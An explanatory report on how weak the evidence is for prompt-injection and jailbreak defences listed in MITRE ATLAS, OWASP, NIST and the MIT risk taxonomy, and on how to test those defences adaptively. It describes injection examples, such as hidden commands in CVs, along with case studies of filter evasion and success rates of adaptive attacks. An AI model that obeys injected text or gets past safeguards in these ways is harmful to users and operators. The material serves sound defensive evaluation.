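# How strong is the evidence behind mitigations catalogued in AI risk databases?

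## What the catalogues are and what they are meant to stop

A catalogue of AI risks is a public database, framework or list of ways AI systems can fail or be attacked, along with recommended mitigations, which are actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gathers 831 mitigations from 13 earlier frameworks, ranging from whistleblower protection to emergency shutdown plans. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), which covers attacks on AI systems and countermeasures to them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) publishes a Top 10 of risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Its intended readers are developers, software architects and the people who run security in companies.

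Some of the listed measures address prompt-level attacks, which work through the text or other content that someone gives a model. The attacker needs only a way to supply that content, not a stolen password or a bug in the code.

The strength of the evidence for those measures matters because many people rely on the lists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative names developers, businesses, evaluators, auditors, policymakers and regulators among its users. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of its current list within 48 hours. A developer may pick a safeguard from such a list, and a buyer may then ask vendors whether they have it. The lists can also shape audits. *SAFE-AI Full Report* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for selecting and assessing security controls, based on ATLAS and the standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).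 Each person who uses a measure could reasonably assume that somebody earlier had checked whether it works.

The layout of a catalogue can encourage the mistake. In ATLAS, attack techniques have a maturity label (feasible, demonstrated or realized), which gives readers some idea of how strong the evidence for the attack is. Mitigation entries have a description, dates and sometimes references, but no label for how well the mitigation works.

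The OWASP ranking doesn't fill the gap either, because it is based on evidence about the risks, not the remedies. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote of practitioners carries three quarters of the weight, and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents carries the rest. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so few clean attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims failed to notice attacks or didn't report them. Even if defence does explain the low count, the count doesn't show which defence worked.

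The compilers mostly don't claim to have proved that the mitigations work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, describes the limitations of widely used mitigations and calls its guidance voluntary. In its entry on protective instructions, MITRE tells readers to keep testing and updating them as attack techniques change.

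### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, suppose a developer sets up a homework tutor to give hints but never write whole essays. A pupil asks for a story in which a character reads aloud a finished essay on the homework topic, and the tutor writes it. In serious cases the user wants dangerous material, but the user is still the attacker and the developer's rules are still the target.

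Prompt injection is text from an attacker, often hidden in content the model reads, that makes the system act against its user's or operator's intent. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the text into the chat box, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides it in a web page, email or document that the system will process. A customer carries out a direct injection by typing a message that makes an airline's booking assistant ignore its instructions and answer everything in pirate rhyme. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of the indirect form, in which a recruiter uses a model to score CVs and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model follows the line as if the recruiter had written it, and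 the recruiter may never find out.

Writers disagree about where jailbreaking ends and prompt injection begins. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classifies an attack by whose intent it violates. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the intent of the user. An earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy filed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which the software developer Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. As a result of this disagreement, an entry headed "prompt injection" may cover jailbreaks in one catalogue and leave them out in another. The difference matters because testing a filter on CVs with hidden commands, for example, reveals almost nothing about how well it stops jailbreaks.

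### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

The CV trick looks like a bug that a competent programmer should be able to fix, and programmers can already prevent an older attack called SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a form field, such as the surname box, and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the command and the surname to the database separately. As David C explains, the database engine can then never interpret the surname as an instruction.

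A language model has no equivalent. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line both enter that calculation as tokens. A developer can label the CV as data, but the labels are tokens too, and only training makes the model likely to heed them. That tendency can be strong, but it isn't a guarantee, and attackers look for wording that gets the model to ignore the labels.

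David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and warns against products whose sellers say they can "stop" it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, gave the same diagnosis at a security conference. Fogel added that injection is more dangerous in agents, which are models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf, because a successful attack can set off a chain of real actions instead of just producing a bad answer. These arguments are based on how the systems are built. They give good reason to distrust guarantees, but finding out how much a given defence helps requires testing.

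Perfectly separating instructions from data would still not prevent jailbreaks like the pupil's, because the pupil is a legitimate user whose instructions the tutor should usually follow. The developer also needs the model to tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, and the pupil's looked like an ordinary request for creative writing.

### Four kinds of defence

Catalogues recommend four main kinds of defence against these attacks:

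- Protective instructions are text that the developer adds to the prompt, such as a warning to treat every CV as untrusted material.
- Training changes the model itself, for example by giving it examples of attacks together with the right response.
- Filters are separate checks, often smaller models, that inspect what goes into or comes out of the main model and block whatever looks like an attack.
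- System-level controls are limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as restricted permissions.

ATLAS has entries for all four, under the names Guidelines, Model Alignment, Guardrails and, for agents, various kinds of permissions configuration.

Instructions, training and filters are meant to stop the attack from succeeding against the model, while system-level controls limit the damage when it does. If the recruiter's software lets the model write only a score, a hidden line can still win one candidate an undeserved interview, but it cannot make the model email the other CVs to a stranger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP now recommends assuming an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary and limiting what the model may do. These limits can also fail, as in the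 attacks Fogel described, where a list of pre-approved commands made the attacker's work easier because it already included the commands the agent needed.

### How tests measure a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of either attempts or test cases in which the attack reaches its goal. These two shares can differ widely. The false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a defence wrongly blocks, is also needed, because a filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

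Neither figure means much without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The job candidate wants an interview, can alter one CV, and learns the outcome weeks later from a letter. With a copy of the screening software at home, the same candidate could try a new wording every minute until one worked. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model: the attacker may see its internal workings, only its output and the probabilities it assigned, or only the final text. They also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much harder it makes an attack.

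Most of what follows depends on the difference between static and adaptive tests. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that someone collected before examining the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Static tests take little effort to run and anyone can repeat them, so they are useful for checking whether a new version of a product has got worse. But the attacks are old. They worked on some earlier model when they were published, and the people who built the defence may well have known about them.

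Suppose a firm buys a filter for its CV screener and tests it on 100 known prompt injections, trying each one once. The filter stops 99, so the attack success rate is 1%, whether the firm counts attempts or test cases. The filter also blocks 2 of 100 honest CVs, including one from a security researcher who lists prompt injection as a speciality, so the false positive rate is 2%.

Suppose an attacker rewords each of the 99 injections that failed, learning from each failure, and gets every one through on its twentieth attempt. The attacker has now succeeded in all 100 test cases, so the attack success rate by case has risen from 1% to 100%, even though the filter hasn't changed. The rate by attempt is about 5%, or 100 successes in 1,981 attempts. Both figures are correct. The rate by attempt is closer to the risk from a candidate who applies once, while the rate by case is closer to the risk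 from someone who can query the system many times.

An attacker doesn't need to be clever to succeed. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 blind tries would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from failures should do better. David C makes the same point about filters that look for known phrases, since an attack can be reworded endlessly.

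These numbers are invented, but real defences have shown the same pattern. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although attack success rates for most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero. Anyone deciding how far to trust a listed mitigation therefore needs to know whether the listed defences have been tested against adaptive attackers, and how often catalogues recommend controls that such attackers have broken.

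A defence counts as broken when an adaptive test raises the attack success rate above a threshold. Anyone counting broken defences has to state the threshold each time, because a rate that is tolerable in a homework tutor could be ruinous in an agent with access to a bank account. Counting is also difficult because researchers break a specific, named method or product, whereas a catalogue entry often covers a class as broad as "guardrails".

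## Reading an entry and turning it into a testable claim

A mitigation's catalogue entry is usually a name and a short description of something to do. To test the mitigation, someone has to choose a product, an attack to try on it and something to compare it with. Catalogues rarely specify these, largely because of how their compilers collected the entries.

### Where the MIT entries come from

The MIT database compiles other people's lists of mitigations. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) chose 13 documents from 2023 to 2025 and copied out the 831 mitigations they found. The documents include government guidance, academic papers and a California bill that the governor vetoed. Each entry has an identifier, a name and a description, but no field for a test or its result.

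To be included in the database, an item had to be an action that makes a risk less likely or less harmful. Taken literally, this rule would require somebody to know that an action reduces a risk before adding it. The team didn't try to establish that, and a rapid scan of 13 documents couldn't have done so. In practice, "mitigation" in the database describes what an action is meant to do, not whether it works.

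The copying from source documents seems reliable. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier write-up by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports that the team tried using AI assistants and found that they missed some mitigations, merged others and occasionally made one up. Team members then rechecked the documents by hand. A reader can therefore trust an entry to reflect its source document, but has to open that document to find out what its authors knew.

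Only 101 of the 831 entries (12%) are technical, and 60 of those are in the two subcategories closest to prompt defence. Model safety engineering has 38 entries on methods that constrain a model's behaviour and protect it from exploitation. Content safety controls has 22 entries on tools that detect, filter or label AI-generated content. The total of 60 is only a rough count of relevant entries, because these subcategories also cover measures that don't prevent jailbreaks, such as labels for tracing an image's origin, and some relevant measures are in other subcategories, such as the nine entries on model alignment. The largest subcategory, testing and auditing, has 127 entries.

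Many entries also don't name a risk, and without one there is no bad event for a tester to count. Four of the 13 documents, which supplied 71 entries, map no mitigation to any risk. Seven map them explicitly and two only by implication. An explicit mapping can still be too vague to test. Saeri and colleagues give the example of "implement AI alignment validation system", which its source document maps to the risk of an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Sixteen entries, including "avoiding hype", fitted no subcategory.

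Saeri and colleagues write that their taxonomy doesn't evaluate mitigations' effectiveness, cost or interactions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also publishes guidance telling AI assistants that use its website to distinguish clearly between mitigation actions and evidence about their effectiveness. People who use the database should make the same distinction.

### What ATLAS records about attacks and remedies

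ATLAS provides more information on attacks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique's maturity label shows the level of evidence behind its use. A technique is feasible if it has worked in a research setting, demonstrated if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The July 2026 data from MITRE contains 37 mitigations, numbered M0000 to M0036, and none has such a label. At least 31 also have no references listed. Five have references, which mostly explain what a measure is or how to carry it out. For model alignment, for instance, MITRE cites explainers from IBM and NVIDIA, a guide from Meta and three research papers on training methods. For red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, it cites playbooks and lessons from practice.

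A measure with an empty reference list may still have been tested. Encryption, which is also in ATLAS, has decades of research behind it, and MITRE may have thought a citation unnecessary. But the entry doesn't help the reader find that research or distinguish encryption from measures that have hardly been tested.

MITRE couldn't simply copy the maturity field from attacks to mitigations, because one success proves that an attack is possible but proves very little about a defence, which may fail against a different attack. If MITRE labelled guardrails "realized" because one company had once blocked one injection, the label would be accurate but badly misleading. A useful field would also have to record who attacked the defence in testing, how hard they tried and how often they got through.

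MITRE links mitigations to the techniques they address. Each link has a one-sentence explanation but cites no source. Seven mitigations link to prompt injection, and four of those also link to jailbreaks.

| ATLAS entry | Effect on prompt injection, as MITRE describes it | Also linked to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Access control in production (M0019) | Prevents adversaries from injecting malicious prompts | No |
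| Guardrails (M0020) | Can prevent harmful inputs that lead to injection | Yes |
| Guidelines (M0021) | Can instruct the model to refuse unsafe inputs | Yes |
| Model alignment (M0022) | Can guide the model away from unsafe prompts and responses | Yes |
| Telemetry logging (M0024) | Can help identify unsafe prompts that someone has submitted | No |
| Input and output validation for agents (M0033) | Can prevent adversaries from executing injections | No |
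| AI red team (M0035) | Tests for failures so that developers can fix them | Yes |

These kinds of help are very different, but a single column headed "mitigates" doesn't distinguish them. A log may reveal an attack afterwards, but it doesn't stop one unless somebody acts on it. Access control can keep strangers away from the recruiter's CV screener, but it doesn't block the hidden line in the CV, because the recruiter who uploads the file is an authorised user.

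The wording also makes several claims nearly impossible to refute. A guardrail "can prevent" harmful inputs if it has ever stopped one. The sentence on guidelines is even weaker, because a developer can always instruct a model to refuse. The claim worth testing is that the model follows that instruction when an attacker is working against it. MITRE uses the sentence on guidelines for five of the eight techniques linked to that entry.

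Some ATLAS entries are more specific than others. In its entry on limiting the number of queries, MITRE warns that the limits may not help against attacks that need few requests. In its entry on cleaning up the inputs of predictive models, such as image classifiers, it advises testing against adaptive adversaries who take the cleaning into account. A buyer of guardrails would want the same advice, but for guardrails MITRE gives more general recommendations of continuous evaluation, red teaming and updates. Some ATLAS entries still name outdated defences, so a recent edition date doesn't guarantee that the entries are current.

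Some of the most useful evidence about defences is in another part of ATLAS, its case studies of attacks. In one, researchers got an email past Microsoft's classifier for indirect prompt injection and induced the Copilot assistant to disclose sensitive information. In another, a group called Storm-2139 got past content filters on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and sold access to other people. The filters had blocked some of the group's attempts, but the case study gives no count of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. All 23 links from the guardrails entry lead to attack techniques, so readers have to find the relevant case studies themselves.

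### The guardrails and guidelines entries

MITRE defines guardrails as safety controls between users, tools and models that evaluate prompts, retrieved documents, outputs and an agent's actions. Developers can build them from fixed rules, such as blocklists and permission checks, or from AI, for example by having a second model judge the output of the first. MITRE gives eight kinds of example:

- screening what users type;
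- scanning what the model writes;
- enforcing system instructions and policies;
- checking tool calls before they run;
- filtering retrieved documents;
- comparing answers with trusted sources;
- redacting secrets and personal data;
- enforcing a fixed format on outputs.

Most of these are filters, but a permission check is a system-level control, and enforcing system instructions overlaps with the guidelines entry. An organisation that adopted any one of the eight could reasonably tell an auditor that it had guardrails. There are 255 (2⁸ − 1) combinations of the eight that would satisfy the entry, and organisations using the same combination could still choose different products and sensitivity settings.

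MITRE gives the entry four references: the OWASP Top 10, an advice article from the software company Datadog, Microsoft's overview of Azure AI Content Safety, and NVIDIA's guide to the types of guardrail in its NeMo Guardrails library. MITRE attaches them to the list of examples, and they are reasonable sources for that because vendors know what their products are meant to do. But MITRE cites no independent measurement of whether any of the products works as intended.

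The guidelines entry covers instructions, policies and behavioural constraints that a developer gives the model, usually in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's request. For example, MITRE suggests telling the model to treat outside content as untrusted data or to ask for human approval before a risky action. MITRE cites no sources, but it does claim that guidelines are most effective when paired with guardrails. Unlike the wording "can instruct", that claim could be contradicted by a test.

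### OWASP and NIST

OWASP published its current list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each entry describes a risk, attack scenarios, and mitigations such as guardrails, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The entry on prompt injection is LLM01:2026.

The year in the identifier matters because an entry's scope can change. According to Invicti, OWASP widened the entry to cover cross-modal attacks, in which a picture or sound can carry the instruction, and injections that persist in an agent's memory. It also now covers how far the damage can spread when an agent is compromised. Suppose a vendor tested a filter on typed English messages in 2025 and advertised it as protection against OWASP's top risk. The result may still be valid, but it now applies to a smaller share of what the entry covers.

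Cyber Security News reports that 6,639 of the incidents OWASP used in its ranking contained enough detail to classify. Those incidents can show what kinds of failure reach public databases. But to estimate how much a filter helps, an analyst would need to know which of the affected systems had one, and how many similar systems, with and without a filter, had no incidents. Public databases of failures don't normally include systems that had no incidents.

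HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the project leads' advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." A reader can infer from this that guardrails won't provide complete protection, but not how much protection to expect.

NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) is the largest single source for the MIT database, with 203 of the 831 entries. Saeri and colleagues class its links between mitigations and risks as explicit, which gives a tester a starting point. But its actions vary widely. One, mentioned by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, is to update the checks an organisation makes before buying a generative AI system. That may be a good idea, but it has no attack success rate. NIST's taxonomy of attacks (NIST AI 100-2), by Vassilev and colleagues, is the better place to start when assessing a prompt defence, because each limitation it states suggests something to test.

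These catalogues are also less independent than they look. MITRE cites OWASP in its guardrails entry and NIST's profile in its red-teaming entry. OWASP, according to HackerDNA, maps each of its risks to both NIST and ATLAS. The MIT team copied its largest batch of entries from NIST. Cross-references help people move between frameworks but don't add evidence that a mitigation works. A buyer who finds guardrails in several catalogues may think several organisations have separately confirmed their value, when the organisations may only have read one another's work.

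### When the evidence is a survey

Some recommendations come with survey percentages, which can look like test results. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four broad risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. They invited 303 people and analysed 76 complete responses. Between 51% and 84% agreed that input and output filtering would be effective, depending on the risk, and 98% considered it technically feasible.

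These figures are percentages of experts, so 84% is not the share of attacks that a filter stops. The outcome is different too, because an expert who agreed that filtering would reduce the risk of a biological attack wasn't estimating how often a jailbreak gets past a particular classifier.

A larger difficulty is that Uuk and colleagues instructed respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. This is a fair way to assess the idea behind a measure such as whistleblower protection without counting bad management against it. For a filter, it comes close to assuming the answer, because a filter that determined attackers can easily evade is arguably not well executed. A respondent could agree with the statement and still expect most filters on the market to fail.

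The written comments suggest that some respondents had such doubts. Several said sophisticated actors might get around filters, and some thought filters were more useful against average users than against determined attackers. Several also pointed out that people can jailbreak models trained to be harmless. These comments address prompt-level attacks more directly than the percentages do, but they are also judgements.

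Uuk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their sample. They chose whom to invite, one in four took part, and another 29 people started the questionnaire without finishing. Only 7.9% of respondents (about six people) worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. Experts on AI safety were the largest group, at 38%, and the others specialised in fields such as elections, discrimination and infrastructure. That breadth suits a survey of risks to society, but many respondents may never have tried to break a filter.

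The survey selected measures partly because experts had already recommended them for similar risks, and it used UK government guidelines as one source for filtering. The MIT team then extracted 28 entries from the survey and 170 from the same guidelines. The same advice can therefore enter the database twice, once from the guidelines and once from the survey, even though nobody has run an experiment in between.

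Expert opinion is still useful. For many governance measures, an experiment would be slow or impossible, and a careful survey may be the best evidence available. A survey can also help researchers decide what to test first. But Uuk and colleagues themselves call for empirical evidence on how effective the measures are, and say their survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some. Filters are easier to test because researchers can attack them with little effort and count the results. Once a good test of a filter exists, there is little reason to rely on what people expected it to show.

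### Five things to name

To turn an entry into a claim that a test could contradict, a reader has to specify the attack, the defence, the attacker, the outcome and the comparison. The guardrails entry is good practice because it specifies none of them. Suppose the recruiter from the CV example wants to know whether guardrails would help.

The first step is to identify the attack. MITRE links guardrails to 23 techniques, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, private data leaks and the exploitation of false information that a model invents. A product that is excellent at spotting leaked phone numbers could still be very bad at spotting hidden commands. The recruiter is worried about indirect prompt injection through an uploaded CV, so only tests of that attack, or a very similar one, will do.

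The next step is to identify the named defence. Of MITRE's eight kinds, the one that fits is a filter that checks documents before they reach the model. The recruiter needs to know the product, its version and its settings. The brand may not be enough, since a library such as NeMo Guardrails contains several types of guardrail and two customers can switch on different ones. The recruiter also needs to know what the filter does when it finds something, because MITRE's definition allows a guardrail to block content, modify it or route it elsewhere. If the filter sends suspicious CVs to a human, the result depends partly on how attentive that person is.

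The attacker may be a lone candidate who wants an interview, or an agency that submits hundreds of CVs for its clients and quickly learns which wordings work. The claim has to include how many tries the attacker gets, what they see after each one and whether they know which filter is in use.

A reader can most easily go wrong in choosing the outcome, because vendors often report how many attacks a filter detects, while the recruiter cares how many succeed. Suppose 200 CVs from unqualified candidates each contain a hidden instruction, and without a filter the model follows 40 of these instructions, an attack success rate of 20%. A filter that detects 180 of the 200 has a detection rate of 90%. If the detected CVs are blocked, the attack success rate with the filter on could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how many of the 20 missed instructions the model follows.

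The attack success rate depends on which 20 CVs got past the filter, not just on how many. If the model would have ignored all 20 anyway, the success rate falls to zero. If the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's weaknesses, about four of the 40 successful attacks should get through, a rate of 2%. But if wording subtle enough to get past the filter also tends to work on the model, all 20 could succeed, and the rate is 10%. The same detection rate is therefore compatible with a filter that eliminates successful attacks and with one that only halves them. To find out which is true, somebody has to run the filter and the model together and look at the scores the candidates receive.

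Finally, the claim needs a comparison. A 5% attack success rate with the filter on doesn't show how much the filter helped, because the model might have resisted the other 95% of attacks by itself. The natural comparison is the same screener on the same CVs with the filter off. Running the same CVs without their hidden lines would also help, because the model may occasionally give an unqualified candidate a high score anyway, and that shouldn't count as a successful attack. Honest CVs from good candidates belong in the test too, to measure the false positive rate.

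The complete claim might read as follows. Version 3 of a given filter, at its default settings, checks each CV before the screening model reads it. The filter at least halves the share of 200 test CVs whose hidden instruction wins an unqualified candidate an interview, compared with the same screener without the filter. The attacker may submit ten versions of each CV and learns only whether each one led to an interview. The filter wrongly blocks at most 1% of honest CVs.

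This claim is much less elegant than "guardrails can prevent harmful inputs", but it makes clear what would count as the filter failing. The recruiter should set the numbers before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that whatever the filter achieved was good enough. Even a perfect score would need careful interpretation, since a filter with a true attack success rate of 1.5% would still block every attack in 200 independent cases about one time in 20. All these figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, so it matters a lot whether the attacker could adapt.

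Turning MITRE's remark that guidelines are most effective when paired with guardrails into a testable claim also requires deciding what it means. It could mean that the pair works better than guidelines alone, or that guidelines contribute more when a filter is present. A test needs four versions of the screener. Suppose attacks succeed in 20% of cases with neither measure, 15% with guidelines alone, 5% with the filter alone and 4% with both. These invented results support the first meaning, since the pair has a lower success rate than guidelines alone, but they contradict the second. Guidelines lower the rate by five percentage points on their own and by only one when the filter is already there. Someone who has bought a filter needs to know which meaning was intended before deciding whether to add guidelines.

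### Why one filter can't settle "guardrails"

Suppose the recruiter's filter passes. Has anyone now shown that guardrails work?

How much a test of one filter tells us about the entry depends on how we read the entry's claim. One good result is enough to prove that some guardrail stops some attacks, which hardly anyone doubted, and one bad result is enough to refute the claim that every guardrail does, which hardly anyone believed. Buyers usually want to know whether a typical guardrail, of the kind they might install, makes a worthwhile difference. A test of one filter is very weak evidence either way, because the tester may have picked an unusually good or bad product, and the test didn't include the other seven kinds of guardrail in the entry.

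The Copilot case in ATLAS shows the same thing from the attacker's side. The researchers got past one classifier in one product at one time. That is strong evidence against relying on that classifier alone, but it is little evidence of whether a permission check, which would also count as a guardrail under the same entry, would have kept the information from leaving.

Testing more products helps, as long as whoever chooses them doesn't know how they will perform. If vendors decide which results to publish, ten good results may only mean that they withheld the bad ones. Each kind of guardrail also needs its own tests, because ten tests of filters on user messages don't cover the filter on retrieved documents that the recruiter needs.

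A result for one defence sometimes applies to others, usually because they share a mechanism. David C's argument about instructions and data applies to any protective instruction, from any vendor, because the instruction reaches the model as tokens alongside the attacker's text. Likewise, if an attack beats a filter because the filter looks for known phrases, other filters that do the same are probably vulnerable too. A fixed list of permitted actions works differently, so the attack gives no particular reason to distrust it. Before extending a result to another product, a reader should be able to say why the attack worked and check that the same reason applies there.

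MITRE could avoid some of this trouble by splitting the guardrails entry into narrower ones, but there are good reasons to leave it broad. Products change every few months, so a public catalogue that named them would quickly go out of date, and it might look like advertising. Even without evidence, a broad entry also helps developers who are planning a system and have thought only about what users type, because it reminds them that documents and tool calls need checking too.

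It is a mistake to treat the entry as the thing that was tested. An assessor can avoid this by listing, under each entry, the named defences that an organisation uses and attaching any evidence to those. For the recruiter, the line under "guardrails" would name the document filter, its version and the test with 200 CVs. If the firm also scans the model's output with an untested product, that product needs its own line, with no evidence listed yet.

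## Checking whether a test let the attacker adapt

The recruiter's list now includes a document filter and a test of it on 200 CVs. If the test was static, a low attack success rate may be weak evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who adapts.

A reader can find out by asking eight questions:

1. Did the attacker know how the defence worked?
2. Did the attacker get feedback on failed attempts?
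3. Did the attacker have a realistic budget of tries, time and money?
4. Did the testers use more than one method of attack?
5. Did people attack the defence as well as programs?
6. Did the testers judge success reliably?
7. Did they measure false alarms and lost usefulness?
8. Can others repeat the test?

The questions about knowledge and feedback come first because an attacker who had neither couldn't adapt, however many attacks the test included. The first five questions matter most when a defence did well, because if an attacker with no knowledge of a defence broke it using one method and ten tries, a better-equipped attacker could have broken it too.

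### What the attacker knew and saw

Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses, which *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates. A defence-adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and how it works. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries something, sees what happens and tries again. An attacker can be adaptive in only one of these senses. For example, a job candidate trying to get past a filter might have read its manual but get only one try, or might know nothing about it but get fifty tries.

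Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because manuals and former employees make it hard to keep secret. Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against one defence from 76% to 95% by giving the attacker a full description of it. They also criticise developers for often testing a defence with a general-purpose attack program from an earlier paper without adapting it. Such a test may miss an obvious weakness even if it uses plenty of computing power.

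Feedback depends on access. The three levels that Nasr and colleagues distinguish change what a result means:

| What the attacker sees | If the attack succeeds | If the defence holds |
|---|---|---|
| Full access: the model's internal workings | Anyone with a copy of the model could do the same, but an outsider might not | Potentially the strongest evidence for the defence |
| Outputs with scores, such as the probability of each token | The attack may be harder against a product that hides its scores | Good evidence for a product that shows only text |
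| Outputs only | The most worrying result, since ordinary users have this access | The weakest evidence, since an attacker who sees more might succeed |

A full-access test gives only "potentially" the strongest evidence because testers may use the access for a poor attack, which a weak defence could survive. With full access, a program can calculate which small changes to a text look most promising. This approach works very well against image classifiers, but Nasr and colleagues found it unreliable against language models. One well-known method needs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that rewrite ordinary text, which can work with outputs alone.

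### How many tries the attacker gets

The attacker's budget alone can determine the result. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 21 scenarios, with each model attacking the others and itself. The defending model must keep a previous user's password secret in one scenario and judge a conference paper by the reviewers' real scores in another. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds per battle and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round.

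When Jain and colleagues counted only the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. When they counted all 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. Both sets of figures come from the same 945 recorded battles and differ only in how many rounds were counted. The number of successes was still rising at the end, from 85 by round 10 to 108 by round 15.

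In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed how much a tailored attack can change a result. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated environments in which an agent does office work, travel booking or banking while reading content that may contain injected instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from the institute and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

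The team developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so it hadn't simply fitted the attacks to the test questions. The attacks also worked in the three environments not used for development. Anyone who saw only the 11% figure would have badly misjudged the agent.

CAISI also found that simply repeating attacks raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Success rates from tests that allow different numbers of attempts therefore can't be compared directly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this to comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another.

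### What zero successes can prove

Suppose the recruiter's filter blocks 300 attempts out of 300. The attacker's true success rate per attempt, *p*, could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the filter blocks all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* ≈ 1%. Any higher *p* would make the chance smaller than 5%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is about 1%.

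For large samples, the bound is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a study finds no cases of a side effect. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

At the 1% bound, 100 independent tries have about a 63% chance of at least one success, as with the blind rewordings earlier. After *n* clean attempts, the upper bound on the chance that an attacker with *k* tries succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*). To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 tries would succeed less than 5% of the time, the tester would need about 5,840 clean attempts. A test of 300 is far too small for that, even though the filter blocked every attempt.

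The 63% figure holds only if every target is equally vulnerable. If one CV in 100 carries an instruction that always works and the instructions in the others never work, the average success rate is also 1%, but repeating the attempts gains nothing. In CAISI's tests, some tasks must have been much harder than others, because if every attempt had had a 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, but the average reached only 80%.

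In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that a jailbreak's chance of success per try varies across harmful requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of harmful requests that the language model has still resisted after *N* tries shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α is small when many requests almost never succeed.

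For example, suppose attacks succeed on 40% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4. Ten times as many tries multiplies the remaining 60% by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, which leaves 24% and gives a predicted success rate of 76% after 1,000 tries. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that first-try rates can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth.

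### An attacker who learns

All these calculations assume that the attacker draws repeatedly from a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who learns changes that set, so the chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next, and a bound calculated from attempts that didn't adapt doesn't apply.

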